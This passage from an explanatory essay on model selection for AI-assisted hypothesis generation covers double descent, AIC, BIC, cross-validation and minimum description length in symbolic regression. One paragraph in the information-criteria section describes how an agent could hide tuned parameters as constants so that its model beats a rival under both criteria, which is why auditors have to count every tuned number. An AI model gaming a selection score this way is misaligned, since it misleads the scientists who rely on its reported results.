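Later studies of polynomials found similar limits. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, fitted 51 noise-free points from a smooth step-shaped curve. The largest error exceeded ten million at degree 50, then fell steeply at higher degrees but never approached zero. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, proved that the smallest-coefficient fit using Chebyshev polynomials, another standard family, flattens towards zero as the degree grows, except for ever narrower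 spikes at the data points. A plain average of the data would usually predict better. They write that this introductory example "remains poorly understood".

### What happens to counting parameters

If a polynomial with 1,001 coefficients can predict nearly as well as one with 4, the number of coefficients is a poor measure of flexibility. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, propose a better count for methods whose prediction at a new point is a weighted sum of the $n$ measured outcomes. If $s_{ij}$ is the weight of measurement $i$ in the prediction at new point $j$, the effective number of parameters over $m$ new points is

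$$p = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}^2$$

If a method predicts by averaging the 10 nearest of 1,000 measurements, each weight is 1/10, the squared weights add up to 1/10, and $p$ is 1,000 × 1/10 = 100. A method that copies the single nearest measurement has a $p$ of 1,000, because it copies all of that measurement's noise. For an ordinary regression with fewer parameters than data, the same sum taken over the original points gives the number of parameters, so a straight line still has a $p$ of 2.

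Curth and colleagues recomputed well-known examples of double descent in decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression. In each, the raw parameter count kept growing past the peak in error, but the effective parameter count on new points did not. Plotted against the effective count, the error followed the traditional U shape. They left open whether this holds for deep neural networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, add that double descent should not appear when training is suitably regularised, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it.

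For models A and B, the raw parameter count is still correct, because ordinary fitting sets every parameter freely. For a neural network, a selection method that penalizes each parameter, as the information criteria AIC and BIC do, would need an effective parameter count instead.

Double descent also doesn't justify letting a hypothesis generator keep its best-scoring formula. A preference for small coefficients among exact fits restrains the degree-1,000 polynomial. An agent that fits thousands of formulas and keeps the one with the lowest error has no such preference unless its designer adds one or the language model happens to propose simple formulas.

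Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that implicit regularisation explains good prediction even in a single model. In classical learning theory, limiting the flexibility of a whole class of models guarantees that a model from that class will probably do about as well on new data as on the data it was fitted to, whatever process generated the data. Implicit regularisation concerns the simplicity of the one model that training selects. They know of no comparable theorem for that, and how simple a single model looks depends on the language used to describe it, as the rescaled polynomials illustrate. Expecting a simple exact fit to predict well therefore means assuming that the process is simple in the same language.

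### New settings, and why a predictor is not yet a theory

Dubova and colleagues leave open how well these very flexible models predict in entirely new settings. The classical guarantees do not answer this question either, because they apply only when new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A theory is often most useful for cases that come from a different source.

Kepler's rules predicted the paths of the planets almost perfectly, but they applied only to orbits. Newton's laws explain Kepler's rules and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could get from predicting orbits to the laws behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted paths in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small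 set of examples of the force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that described these predictions and found a nonsensical law of gravity, which was different for each sample of solar systems.

This result comes from one network trained on simulated data, and a different architecture or training method might do better. But *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that more data of the same kind did not help. The gravitational forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens (units of training data), and the reason was still unclear.

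A black-box model's predictions can be useful, but scientists also need a theory whose assumptions they can question when it fails. If a planet strays from its Newtonian path, astronomers can ask whether there is an unseen mass or whether the law of gravity is wrong. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that a black-box predictor has no explicit structure to question in this way and "can only be re-optimized".

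Dubova and colleagues suggest that scientists first fit a flexible model, which imposes few assumptions, and then compress it into a simpler one. Psychologists did something like this with about 40 million human judgments on moral dilemmas, using a machine-learning model to improve simpler theories of moral judgment. Dubova and colleagues cite evidence that compressing a flexible model can produce a better simple model than fitting the simple model directly to the data. But compression can only extract what the flexible model has learned. The formula search by Vafa and colleagues was a compression of this kind, and it returned nonsense because the forces it described were wrong.

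### Could AI escape human limits?

One argument for parsimony is that people can reason about only so many parts of a model at once. In a footnote, Dubova and colleagues remark that AI-assisted science may move past this limit in how it uses models to guide research. This is plausible to a point, since a computer can work out what a model with hundreds of parts predicts for thousands of possible experiments without any scientist having to hold the model in mind.

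The other reasons for parsimony apply whoever reads the theory. Useless parameters can improve the fit to noisy data whoever proposes them, neither an agent nor a person can recover fine detail from a small dataset, and a misspecified model can misdirect either one's experiments.

Language models also have limits, such as trouble with large puzzles and long logical expressions, so AI may well replace the human limits with different ones.

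People must also judge the result, unless they will accept theories they cannot check. King points out that what a neural network learns is usually implicit, so scientists have to work out its meaning after training. A physicist can spot a false term in a formula, such as the invented resonance in Huang and colleagues' nuclear-physics problem, but the same mistake would be much harder to find inside a large network.

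The table matches each goal to a criterion and applies it to models A and B.

| Goal | Suitable criterion | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new cases under the same conditions | Lowest error on data the search has not used | Either will do; they differ by 0.6% |
| Predict in new settings | Lowest error on data from outside the fitted range | Unknown until someone measures there |
| Find the true structure | Survival of experiments that separate the model from its rivals | B needs more than its 12 points |
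| Give scientists understanding | Few components, each corresponding to something real | B only if its extra parameters have a meaning |
| Guide the next experiment | Several rival models, with most tests where they disagree and some at random | Keep both and measure where they differ most |

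## Information criteria and what they assume

An information criterion adds a penalty for free parameters to a model's misfit, and the model with the lowest total is selected. Hirotugu Akaike introduced the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in the early 1970s, and Gideon Schwarz introduced the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. Standard statistical software computes both, so an agent that writes its own analysis code can compute either with one line of code.

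*What is in the model?* (2025) defines them as

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ell + 2k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ell + k\ln n$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, $k$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ is the number of measurements and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The term $-2\ell$ is the misfit, up to a constant that is the same for every model of the same data. For each parameter, AIC adds 2 regardless of $n$, while BIC adds $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 measurements.

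| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | 2 | 5 |
| Misfit | 1,010 | 998 |
| AIC | 1,014 | 1,008 |
| BIC | 1,023.8 | 1,032.5 |

B wins under AIC and A wins under BIC. The reason lies in where the two penalties come from.

### AIC as a forecast

Fitting the $k$ parameters of a true law lowers its expected misfit from $n$ to $n-k$, because the fit follows some of the noise. This makes the fitted parameters slightly wrong, so the expected misfit on a fresh set of $n$ measurements is $n+k$. AIC corrects for the difference by adding $2k$ to the misfit. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, attribute the difference to using the data twice, once to set the parameters and once to score the result.

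AIC therefore estimates the misfit on new data from the same source. Noise would be expected to supply 3 points of B's 12-point gain. On new data, those 3 points become a 3-point loss, which leaves B ahead by 9 − 3 = 6 points, the difference between 1,014 and 1,008. This estimate is rough because, if the real effect is worth 9 points, B's gain would vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

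When the noise is unknown and the dataset is small, $2k$ is too little. The agent then has to estimate σ from the same residuals that the fit has already shrunk, and AIC tends to choose models that are too complex, as *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes. Hurvich and Tsai's corrected version, from 1989, is

$$\mathrm{AICc} = \mathrm{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

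where $k$ now includes σ. If σ were unknown, A would have 3 parameters and B would have 6. With 20 measurements, the correction would raise B's extra penalty from 6 points to 11. With 1,000 it adds only 0.06.

The usual derivation also assumes that the model contains the true process, and possibly more. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (2026) suggests checking this in practice by testing whether the fit is acceptable on its own. Models A and B both pass, but a good overall fit can hide a mistake about the noise. Suppose the 1,000 measurements are 500 pairs whose members share the same error. The misfit of the true law is still near 1,000, but a useless parameter whose effect varies slowly across the data now improves the fit by 2 points on average instead of 1, and the correct penalty is 4 points per parameter. The penalty for B's three extra parameters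 would then be 12 points, exactly the amount by which they improved the fit.

Takeuchi's 1976 information criterion replaces $k$ with an estimate of how much noise the parameters fit. This helps when the assumed size of the noise is wrong. The form that Zhang and colleagues give still treats the measurements as independent, so it would not account for dependence within the pairs.

### Leaving out one measurement at a time

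Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the misfit on new data more directly. It fits the model to 999 of the 1,000 measurements, predicts the one left out, and repeats this until each measurement has been left out once. In 1977 the statistician Mervyn Stone showed that, under suitable conditions and with enough data, this method chooses the same models as AIC.

For formulas like a polynomial, whose parameters simply multiply known terms, a short calculation shows why. Leaving out measurement $i$ enlarges its miss by a factor of $1/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the influence of that measurement on its own fitted value. These influences add up to $k$. If all 1,000 are equal, each is 0.002 for model A and 0.005 for model B, and the leave-one-out misfits are

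$$\frac{1{,}010}{(1-0.002)^2} \approx 1{,}014.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{998}{(1-0.005)^2} \approx 1{,}008.1$$

These are almost exactly the AIC scores, except when a few measurements dominate the fit. For example, a single measurement at the far end of the range might have an influence of 0.9 on its own fitted value. It would add about 10 points to the leave-one-out misfit but only about 2 to AIC, so an agent that extends a polynomial to reach one distant point should not rely on AIC.

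Leaving out more data at a time makes cross-validation stricter. Zhang and colleagues report that it behaves like BIC when the share of data left out approaches 100% as the dataset grows.

### BIC as an approximate probability

BIC is derived from the probability of each model given the data. By Bayes' theorem, this probability depends on the evidence, which is the likelihood of the data averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) explains that the average matters because a model with many parameters may have one setting that fits very well, but each added parameter increases the volume of settings that fit badly.

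With $n$ measurements, the data typically confine a parameter to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its plausible range. Averaging over the whole range therefore divides the likelihood by about $\sqrt{n}$ for each parameter. On the misfit scale, this adds $2\ln\sqrt{n} = \ln n$ points per parameter, which is BIC's penalty.

For 1,000 measurements, the three extra parameters of model B divide its likelihood by about 31,600, while its better fit multiplies the likelihood by only about 400. The evidence for A is then about 78 times the evidence for B, so A is about 78 times as probable if the two were equally plausible at the start.

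That factor depends on an assumption about the plausible range of each parameter, and BIC fixes the range at a conventional width. If earlier experiments had confined each of B's three extra parameters to a range ten times narrower, and the fitted values fell inside it, the penalty for each parameter would fall by 4.6 points. The total extra penalty would drop from 20.7 points to 6.9, and B would have the better score. An agent that reports only a BIC score has made an unstated choice about prior knowledge.

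### What the two verdicts mean

The two results are compatible. B is likely to predict the next 1,000 measurements slightly better, but the present data are too weak to establish that its extra parameters exist.

Part of the disagreement is over how many false alarms to tolerate. *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion* points out that comparing two models by AIC is closely related to a likelihood ratio test, the standard test of whether a larger model fits significantly better. For three extra parameters, AIC accepts the larger model if the fit improves by more than 6 points. Three useless parameters improve the fit that much in about 11% of datasets. BIC requires an improvement of more than 20.7 points, which happens by chance in about one in 8,300 datasets.

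More measurements could also change which model BIC selects. If B's effect is real, its gain grows in proportion to the data, and BIC would select B over A at about 2,250 measurements.

Instead of choosing one model, a forecaster can average the predictions of all of them. Zhang and colleagues describe doing this with weights proportional to $e^{-S/2}$, where $S$ is a model's AIC or BIC score. The weight is 95% for B under AIC and 99% for A under BIC. Averaging often predicts better than choosing when the data can barely separate the candidates, but the forecaster must still decide which criterion to use because the two give such different weights.

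### Efficiency against consistency

Statisticians judge selection rules by two long-run properties. A rule is consistent if the probability that it picks the true model, or the smallest one that contains the truth, approaches 1 as the data grow. A rule is efficient if the model it picks eventually predicts about as well as the best candidate.

AIC is not consistent. If A is true, AIC prefers B in about 11% of datasets, whether they hold 1,000 or a million measurements, because the penalty and the gain in fit from useless parameters both stay the same size. BIC's penalty grows with the number of measurements, so its error rate falls from 1 in 8,300 at 1,000 measurements to about 1 in 190 million at a million. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) makes the same comparison for a statistical method that explains many variables by a few hidden factors.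 There, too, a constant penalty cannot outgrow the random fluctuations in fit.

If none of the candidates is exactly right and larger ones keep getting closer to the truth, AIC is efficient, and BIC loses accuracy because it leaves out small real effects. If the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, BIC is both efficient and consistent, while AIC remains less efficient because it occasionally includes useless parameters.

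In *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, Yang (2005) proved that no consistent rule can guarantee that its prediction error shrinks at the best possible rate even for the least favorable truth. AIC does meet that standard. Suppose a real effect improves the fit by slightly less than the penalty. Leaving it out adds almost the whole penalty to the prediction error, while estimating it would add only about 1 point. Under BIC, the loss from leaving it out can approach 7 points at 1,000 measurements and 14 at a million, and it keeps growing. A consistent rule needs a growing penalty to exclude useless parameters, and that growth also increases its worst-case loss.

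Efficiency alone is easier to achieve in both situations because it concerns one fixed true distribution at a time. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index, computed from the data, that indicates whether one candidate stands out as a true model would, and uses it to choose between BIC and AIC. Another method, the bridge criterion, has a penalty that rises steeply for small models, as BIC's does, and more gently for large ones.

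Zhang and colleagues reject the common advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation. They prefer BIC when a scientist wants a list of genes that a follow-up study of similar size will confirm. In a small pilot study, where a missed gene may never be studied again, they prefer AIC even though the goal is to explain a disease. Similarly, AIC suits an agent choosing which ideas to test further, since the next experiment will rule out the false ones, and BIC suits an agent deciding whether to report an effect as found.

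### Forster and Sober on why simplicity matters

Philosophers have long asked why anyone should believe a simple theory more readily than a complicated one. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober based an answer on Akaike's result. The larger a family of curves, the more the fit of its best member overstates how well that curve will predict, and counting parameters corrects for this. Simplicity then matters because it helps estimate predictive accuracy, and a theorem, rather than taste, determines how much weight it gets against fit.

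A family of models known to be false can therefore be the right choice. For example, the straight lines that psychologists fit to small datasets may well predict better than a more realistic curve whose parameters cannot be estimated precisely from the data. In the running example, model B's lower AIC is a reason to expect better predictions from B, but it is only weak evidence that B's extra parameters correspond to anything real.

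A main objection is that evidence can support a theory in ways that predictive accuracy does not capture. Newton's case for the inverse-square law rested partly on agreement between separate measurements, since each planet's orbit, analysed alone, gave the same value for the strength of the sun's pull. A defender of AIC can reply that the criterion already rewards such agreement. For the six planets then known, a theory with a separate constant for each planet needs six parameters, while Newton's needs one. If Newton is right, the five extra constants improve the fit score by about 5 points by fitting noise, but AIC penalizes them by 10, so it favors Newton's law by about 5.

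The reply works only in part. AIC would favor Newton by about 5 points whether astronomers had measured the six constants to 10% or to one part in a million, yet agreement to one part in a million is far stronger evidence for a single force. The Bayesian evidence does grow with precision, because more precise measurements could have revealed smaller differences if the constants were free to differ. Forster and Sober's account explains why simplicity helps prediction, but it doesn't settle whether the sun's pull is one force or six.

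### What breaks when an agent searches

*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) observes that AIC works well for a small set of candidates fixed in advance. A hypothesis generator produces a large set of candidates that is not fixed in advance.

Suppose an agent uses 1,000 measurements to test 1,000 irrelevant parameters, adding each one separately to a true law. Each parameter has a 15.7% chance of raising twice the log-likelihood by more than AIC's penalty of 2, so AIC accepts about 157 of them. The chance of exceeding BIC's penalty of 6.9 is 0.86%, so BIC accepts about 9. The chance that BIC rejects all 1,000 is less than 1 in 5,000.

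An agent that kept all 157 terms would also badly misjudge how well its model predicts new data. If the terms do not overlap, they lower the misfit by about 570 points and AIC by about 260, but on new data they would raise the misfit by about 570. AIC's correction of 2 points per parameter is right for a parameter chosen before anyone saw the data, but far too small for one chosen because it happened to fit.

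In *A Simple Information Criterion for Variable Selection in High‐Dimensional Regression*, Pluntz, Dalmasso and colleagues (2024) found the same failure in simulations. They generated data in which 10 of the 100 to 10,000 candidate variables had a real effect, and ran 1,000 simulations in each of 308 settings. They used each criterion to pick one model from a sequence produced by a standard procedure. The model picked using AIC almost always included at least one variable with no real effect. In linear models with unrelated variables, the same was true of BIC when there were only 100 observations or at least 1,000 candidate variables.

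Several newer criteria raise the penalty with the number of candidates $p$. Pluntz and colleagues' own version, the extended AIC, sets the penalty per parameter so that the chance of any false inclusion is about α, a level the user chooses:

$$2\ln p - \ln\ln p - 2\ln\bigl(-\ln(1-\alpha)\bigr) - \ln\pi$$

For 1,000 candidates and α = 5%, the penalty is 16.7 points per parameter. When the data were pure noise, a false variable was selected in 2.9% to 5.5% of simulated datasets, close to the 5% target. The penalty was less reliable when the candidate variables were correlated, with false inclusion rates reaching 25% in some settings with at least 1,000 observations.

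Stricter criteria also miss more. Pluntz and colleagues applied them to 452,914 French reports of adverse drug reactions, looking for which of 1,692 drugs were linked to liver injury. They checked the results against drugs whose effect on the liver was already known:

| Criterion | Drugs flagged | False alarms among drugs of known status | Share of known harmful drugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 187 | 5 of 69 | 48.1% |
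| BIC | 170 | 5 of 65 | 45.1% |
| Extended AIC, α = 5% | 142 | 2 of 55 | 39.8% |
| Modified BIC | 118 | 2 of 48 | 34.6% |

False alarms fell from five to two, but the strictest criterion found 18 fewer of the 133 known harmful drugs than AIC did. For drug safety, finding fewer harmful drugs may be worse than raising a few more false alarms.

These criteria need a value for $p$. A database of drugs supplies one, but an agent that invents formulas has no fixed list of candidates to count. The number of formulas in its log is too low if the agent would have tried others had the first scores been different, and too high to the extent that the formulas overlap. Pluntz and colleagues suggest replacing $p$ with an effective number of independent tests, an idea from genetics, but there is no obvious way to compute that number for formulas written by a language model.

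An agent can also lower $k$ without changing any predictions. If it types the fitted values of B's three extra parameters into the formula as constants, B appears to have 2 free parameters. Its AIC drops to 1,002 and its BIC to 1,011.8, so it beats A under both criteria. An auditor has to count every number that anyone tuned to the data, including any that appear as constants.

### What a parameter count leaves out

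The AIC and BIC penalties ignore the form of an equation, even when its parameters are counted correctly. Both criteria give the very flexible curve $\sin(\alpha x)$ the same penalty as a straight line whose only parameter is its slope.

The small wave from the first section shows how much this can matter. It counts as three parameters but gains around 13 points from noise. AIC penalizes it by 6 points and would favor it in practically every dataset that contains no wave. BIC penalizes it by 20.7 points and would favor it in about 2% of such datasets.

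*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives an example where a model with one input variable overfits more than a model with two. It also gives pairs of models where, as the data grow, BIC is certain to choose the one with fewer parameters, although the other would predict a new copy of the data better.

BIC also gives two equations the same penalty if they have the same number of parameters. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that when the candidates are all possible formulas, this implies a preference for complicated ones as a group. If every formula is equally plausible beforehand, the complicated ones have more total probability because there are exponentially more of them. With ten operators there are about 100 structures of length two and 100 million of length eight, so the long ones start with a million times the total probability. Enough data will outweigh any such starting advantage,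 but an agent with 1,000 measurements and millions of formulas may have far too little.

### Large datasets

The gain from a real effect grows in proportion to the data. AIC's penalty does not grow at all, and BIC's grows only with the logarithm. If the effect described by model B is real, more measurements of the same kind would give the following figures, where the last column shows how large an error in a law one extra parameter must correct to pass BIC:

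| Measurements | B's expected gain | AIC's extra penalty | BIC's extra penalty | Smallest error that passes BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 20.7 | 0.083σ |
| 10,000 | 93 | 6 | 27.6 | 0.030σ |
| 100,000 | 903 | 6 | 34.5 | 0.011σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9,003 | 6 | 41.4 | 0.004σ |

At a million measurements, B's gain is more than 200 times the larger penalty. BIC favors adding a parameter that corrects an error of only 0.4% of the noise, and almost any formula for a real process is wrong by at least that much somewhere. An agent could therefore keep adding terms that each describe a real pattern in the data, until the theory was too complicated for anyone to use, even though it did not overfit.

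Many of the real patterns in the data may have nothing to do with the process being studied. Suppose the million measurements came from 1,000 sessions of 1,000 each, and small calibration differences shifted all the readings in a session by the same amount, typically 0.2σ, which would be hard to see in any single reading. A useless parameter that varies from session to session would gain about 41 points on average, because the shifts do not average out within a session. Three such parameters would gain about 123 points, three times BIC's penalty for them. Collecting more readings per session would make this worse.

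The overall misfit is not much help either. With a million measurements, the misfit of the true law varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1,400 points, but misjudging the noise level σ by 1% shifts it by about 20,000. A failed fit may therefore mean only that the noise estimate was slightly wrong.

The size of the effect becomes a better guide than its score. With more data, model B's correction is still about 0.095σ, and its typical prediction error is still less than half a percent smaller than A's. Before the search, a scientist can decide how large a correction would matter for their purpose, and ask the agent to report the size of every proposed term in physical units, along with how much the term reduces the misfit. The scientist can then test any term that is large enough against measurements from another instrument, where a calibration error should change or vanish and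 a real effect should keep its size.

A size cutoff can exclude a small discrepancy that matters. Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Observations by many astronomers over more than a century had shown the excess, so a faulty instrument was an unlikely explanation, and general relativity later accounted for it.

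## Description length for equations found by search

AIC and BIC ignore the form of an equation. This matters most in symbolic regression, the search for equations that fit data, because the search varies the form as well as the constants. Any hypothesis generator that writes formulas is doing symbolic regression. Description length measures an equation's form, constants and remaining errors in one unit, so a selector can add them up.

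### A message in two parts

Suppose a scientist wants to send the results of the 1,000 measurements to a colleague who already knows the conditions of each one. She could send the raw numbers. Or she could send an equation, followed by the amount by which each measurement misses its prediction. A good equation leaves small misses, which take less information to write down. The description length of the data $D$ is the total for both parts:

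$$L(D) = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The minimum description length (MDL) rule, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, adds the length of the hypothesis $H$, meaning the equation with its constants, to the length of the data when described using $H$. It picks the equation with the smallest total. An equation that fits every measurement exactly leaves nothing more to describe in the data, but is very long itself. The equation "always zero" takes almost no space to write down, but all of the data must still be described.

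An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more likely messages. The best length for a message of probability $P$ is $-\ln P$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so a message with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 6.9 nats. The length of the second part of the description is therefore minus the log-likelihood, or half the misfit, up to a constant.

Conversely, describing a hypothesis in $L$ nats amounts to giving it a prior probability of $e^{-L}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies this prior by the likelihood, and taking minus the logarithm turns the product into the sum above. The hypothesis with the shortest total description is therefore the most probable, and a hypothesis whose description is 2.3 nats shorter than a rival's is about ten times as probable. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show that the same identity holds for equations with unknown constants if the likelihood in the sum is averaged over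 the constants' possible values.

### What an equation costs

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, derived a description length for equations:

$$L(D) = -\ln\hat{\mathcal{L}} + \omega\ln u + \sum_j \ln c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ln|\hat\theta_i| + \tfrac12\ln I_{ii}\right) - \tfrac{k}{2}\ln 3$$

The first term is the fit, minus the log of the likelihood at the best parameter values.

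The second term is the number of nats needed to encode the equation's structure. Any equation can be drawn as a tree, with operations at the branch points and variables and parameters at the ends. The straight line $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x$ has five nodes: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, $x$ and two parameters. It has four distinct symbols, because both parameters count as one. Naming one of $u$ symbols at each of $\omega$ nodes takes $\omega \ln u$ nats.

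The $c_j$ are whole numbers that appear when an equation is simplified. For example, $x + x$ becomes $2x$, and the 2 adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, to the description length.

The remaining terms are the nats needed to encode the $k$ fitted parameters, each of which the sender has to round. Coarse rounding saves digits but worsens the fit, and the best compromise is a rounding step of $\sqrt{12/I_{ii}}$, where $I_{ii}$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. That step is about 3.5 times the parameter's standard error. A slope of 2 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 4.7 nats to encode, including 0.7 for its sign. With 100 times as much data, the standard error would be ten times smaller and the slope would take 2.3 more nats. BIC's penalty grows at the same rate.

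Unlike BIC, this formula also penalizes parameters that need fine tuning. The very flexible curve $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one parameter, but matching the signs of more points takes more digits of α. If the data fixed α at 317 with a standard error of 0.001, encoding α would add 12.1 nats to the description length.

Bartlett and colleagues set a parameter to zero when it is smaller than its own rounding step. For a coefficient whose term does not overlap with others, this happens when the term reduces the misfit by less than 12 points.

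### Model A and model B in nats

Suppose model A is the straight line and model B is a formula with 17 nodes and 7 distinct symbols. Before the cost of the parameters, their description lengths are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit (half the misfit) | 505 | 499 |
| Structure | 6.9 | 33.1 |
| Total | 511.9 | 532.1 |

B fits better by 6 nats, but its structure takes 26 more nats to describe, so A's description is about 20 nats shorter before counting parameters. Counting them would probably widen the gap, since B has three more, though those three might be rounded to zero. If B's 12-point gain came equally from three separate terms, each would contribute 4 points. The rule requires 12 to keep a coefficient, so it would set all three to zero.

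More data could reverse the result, because B's structure adds the same amount to its description length however many measurements there are. If B's effect is real, B would overtake A at roughly 6,000 measurements, compared with about 2,250 under BIC. Bartlett and colleagues describe MDL as conservative for this reason. It should recover the equation that generated the data only when the data are plentiful and precise enough.

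### The cost of naming a candidate

Description length can also account for the search. If an agent works through a fixed list of 1,000 candidates, the sender has to name the chosen one, which takes $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. Model A is the accepted law, so it can be the default and need no name. B led by 6 points under AIC, or 3 nats, which is less than the 6.9 nats needed to name it, so A is now preferred.

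This 6.9-nat penalty is reasonable. It equals 13.8 points of misfit, which is more than the 11.5 points by which the best of 1,000 useless one-parameter terms typically reduces misfit by fitting noise. The penalty rises by only 2.3 nats each time the list of terms grows tenfold.

A structural code already includes this penalty. It takes 33.1 nats to specify B's structure among the $7^{17}$ (about 230 trillion) ways to fill 17 places with 7 symbols. Adding 6.9 nats would penalize B twice for the same choice, so a selector should use only one of the two penalties.

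The structural code is safer for a hypothesis generator. The shorter code, which identifies a formula by its place in a list, is valid only if the list existed before anyone saw the data, because otherwise the receiver would not have it. An agent that writes new candidates in response to earlier scores has no such list. The length of a formula's structural code does not depend on how many other formulas the agent tried first.

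Penalizing description length gives some protection against equations that fit well by chance. If A is true, the chance that a particular rival, with its constants written in, makes the data at least 1,000 times as probable as A does is at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose a rival passes only if its log-likelihood exceeds A's by the rival's full description length plus 3 nats. In a complete code, the prior probabilities of all the rivals add up to no more than one, so the chance that any of them passes is at most $e^{-3}$, or 5%, however many formulas the agent tries. This bound holds only roughly for the formula above, which omits some small terms, such as the length needed to specify which symbols the equation uses.

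### Searching every short formula

Bartlett and colleagues' program, Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, generates every formula up to a size limit. From eight symbols, it builds 5.2 million valid formulas of up to ten nodes, which represent 134,234 distinct functions. It fits these functions to data and ranks them by description length. It also keeps different ways of writing the same function, since one may be shorter than another.

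Other programs often miss good formulas that an exhaustive search finds. Desmond describes a test on 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve, in which the exhaustive program found the seven-node formula. Only one of five other leading programs found a bell curve, and it wrote the formula in a longer form than necessary.

The number of formulas grows exponentially with size, so exhaustive search is practical only up to about ten nodes. Model B has 17, far above that limit. A language model or some other proposer still has to guess longer formulas, but the description length can rank those guesses too.

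Many symbolic regression programs produce a Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be made more accurate without becoming more complex. With no single score to rank these models, the programs choose one by a rule of thumb, such as taking the point where accuracy improves most sharply. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested this on the simplest case, a constant plus noise. With its default settings, PySR, a popular program, chose a formula more complex than the constant in every test. The constant is the simplest model on the frontier, so its accuracy can't be a sharp improvement over a simpler model's. A program that minimizes description length chose the constant every time.

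### Seven formulas and 700 false rivals

*A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, presented at the GECCO conference on evolutionary computation in July 2026, tests the criteria on seven known functions and overfitted alternatives to each. For each function, the experimenters generated 100 training points, with noise equal to 10% of the spread in the function's values. They then replaced random parts of the true formula with random expressions and fitted the constants, repeating this until they had 100 false formulas that each fit the training points better than the original. They ranked the candidates by each criterion and measured how well its top choices predicted 10,000 noise-free points.

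MDL's top choices had the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven functions. On the remaining one, it preferred formulas too simple to follow the true shape. The ranks given to the true formula were:

| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 5.1 | 2 | 8 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 | 11 |
| AIC with small-sample correction | 7.4 | 4 | 12 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 | 15 |
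| Estimated prediction error from simulated noise | 31.7 | 7 | 74 |
| Training error alone | 61.7 | 21 | 91 |

No criterion ranked the true formula first on any function. MDL's lead over BIC is small, and BIC ranked the true formula higher on four of the seven functions. The difference between training error alone and scores that also penalize complexity is large.

The test conditions favored the criteria in several ways. The experimenters gave AIC, BIC and MDL the true noise level, which scientists often do not know. An error in the noise level changes the balance between fit and structure. For models A and B, assuming half the true σ would make every difference in misfit four times as large, and B's lead in fit would grow from 6 nats to 24, almost enough to offset the penalty for its extra structure. The study also used only one noise level, always included the true formula among the candidates,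 and applied the criteria after the search instead of using them to guide it.

Results on real data are less encouraging. The study cites a comparison by Ramlan and colleagues in which no criterion was reliable across all 20 datasets. Criteria that put most weight on accuracy often overfitted, and those that favored simplicity underfitted. *Are you sure?* (Reuter and de Franca, 2026), a survey of how symbolic regression handles uncertainty, found only three relevant papers on model selection, not counting routine uses of AIC and BIC.

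### Dark matter haloes

Astronomers believe that galaxies and clusters of galaxies sit inside large clouds of dark matter called haloes. Simulations suggest that a halo's density at distance $r$ from its centre follows the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) formula, $\theta_0/(r(\theta_1 + r)^2)$. Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, asked how good the data would have to be for an exhaustive search to find this formula. They simulated measurements, at six noise levels, of 150 clusters that follow the formula exactly, and ranked 36,217 formulas by description length.

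With noise of 5% or less, the true formula came first. The 5% case shows how the parts of the description length trade off, using two variants in which the exponent 2 becomes a free parameter:

| Formula | Fit | Parameters | Structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 618 | 1,043 | 24 | 1,686 |
| One free exponent for all clusters | 618 | 1,054 | 25 | 1,697 |
| A free exponent for each cluster | 546 | 1,597 | 25 | 2,167 |

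Giving each of the 150 clusters its own exponent improves the fit by 73 nats. That is about half a nat, or one point of misfit, per exponent, which is what a useless parameter gains by fitting noise. Writing down the 150 exponents takes 554 nats, so the formula falls to 40th place. When all the clusters share one exponent, its best value is 2.024, close to the true value of 2, but it improves the fit by less than 1 nat and takes about 11 nats to write down.

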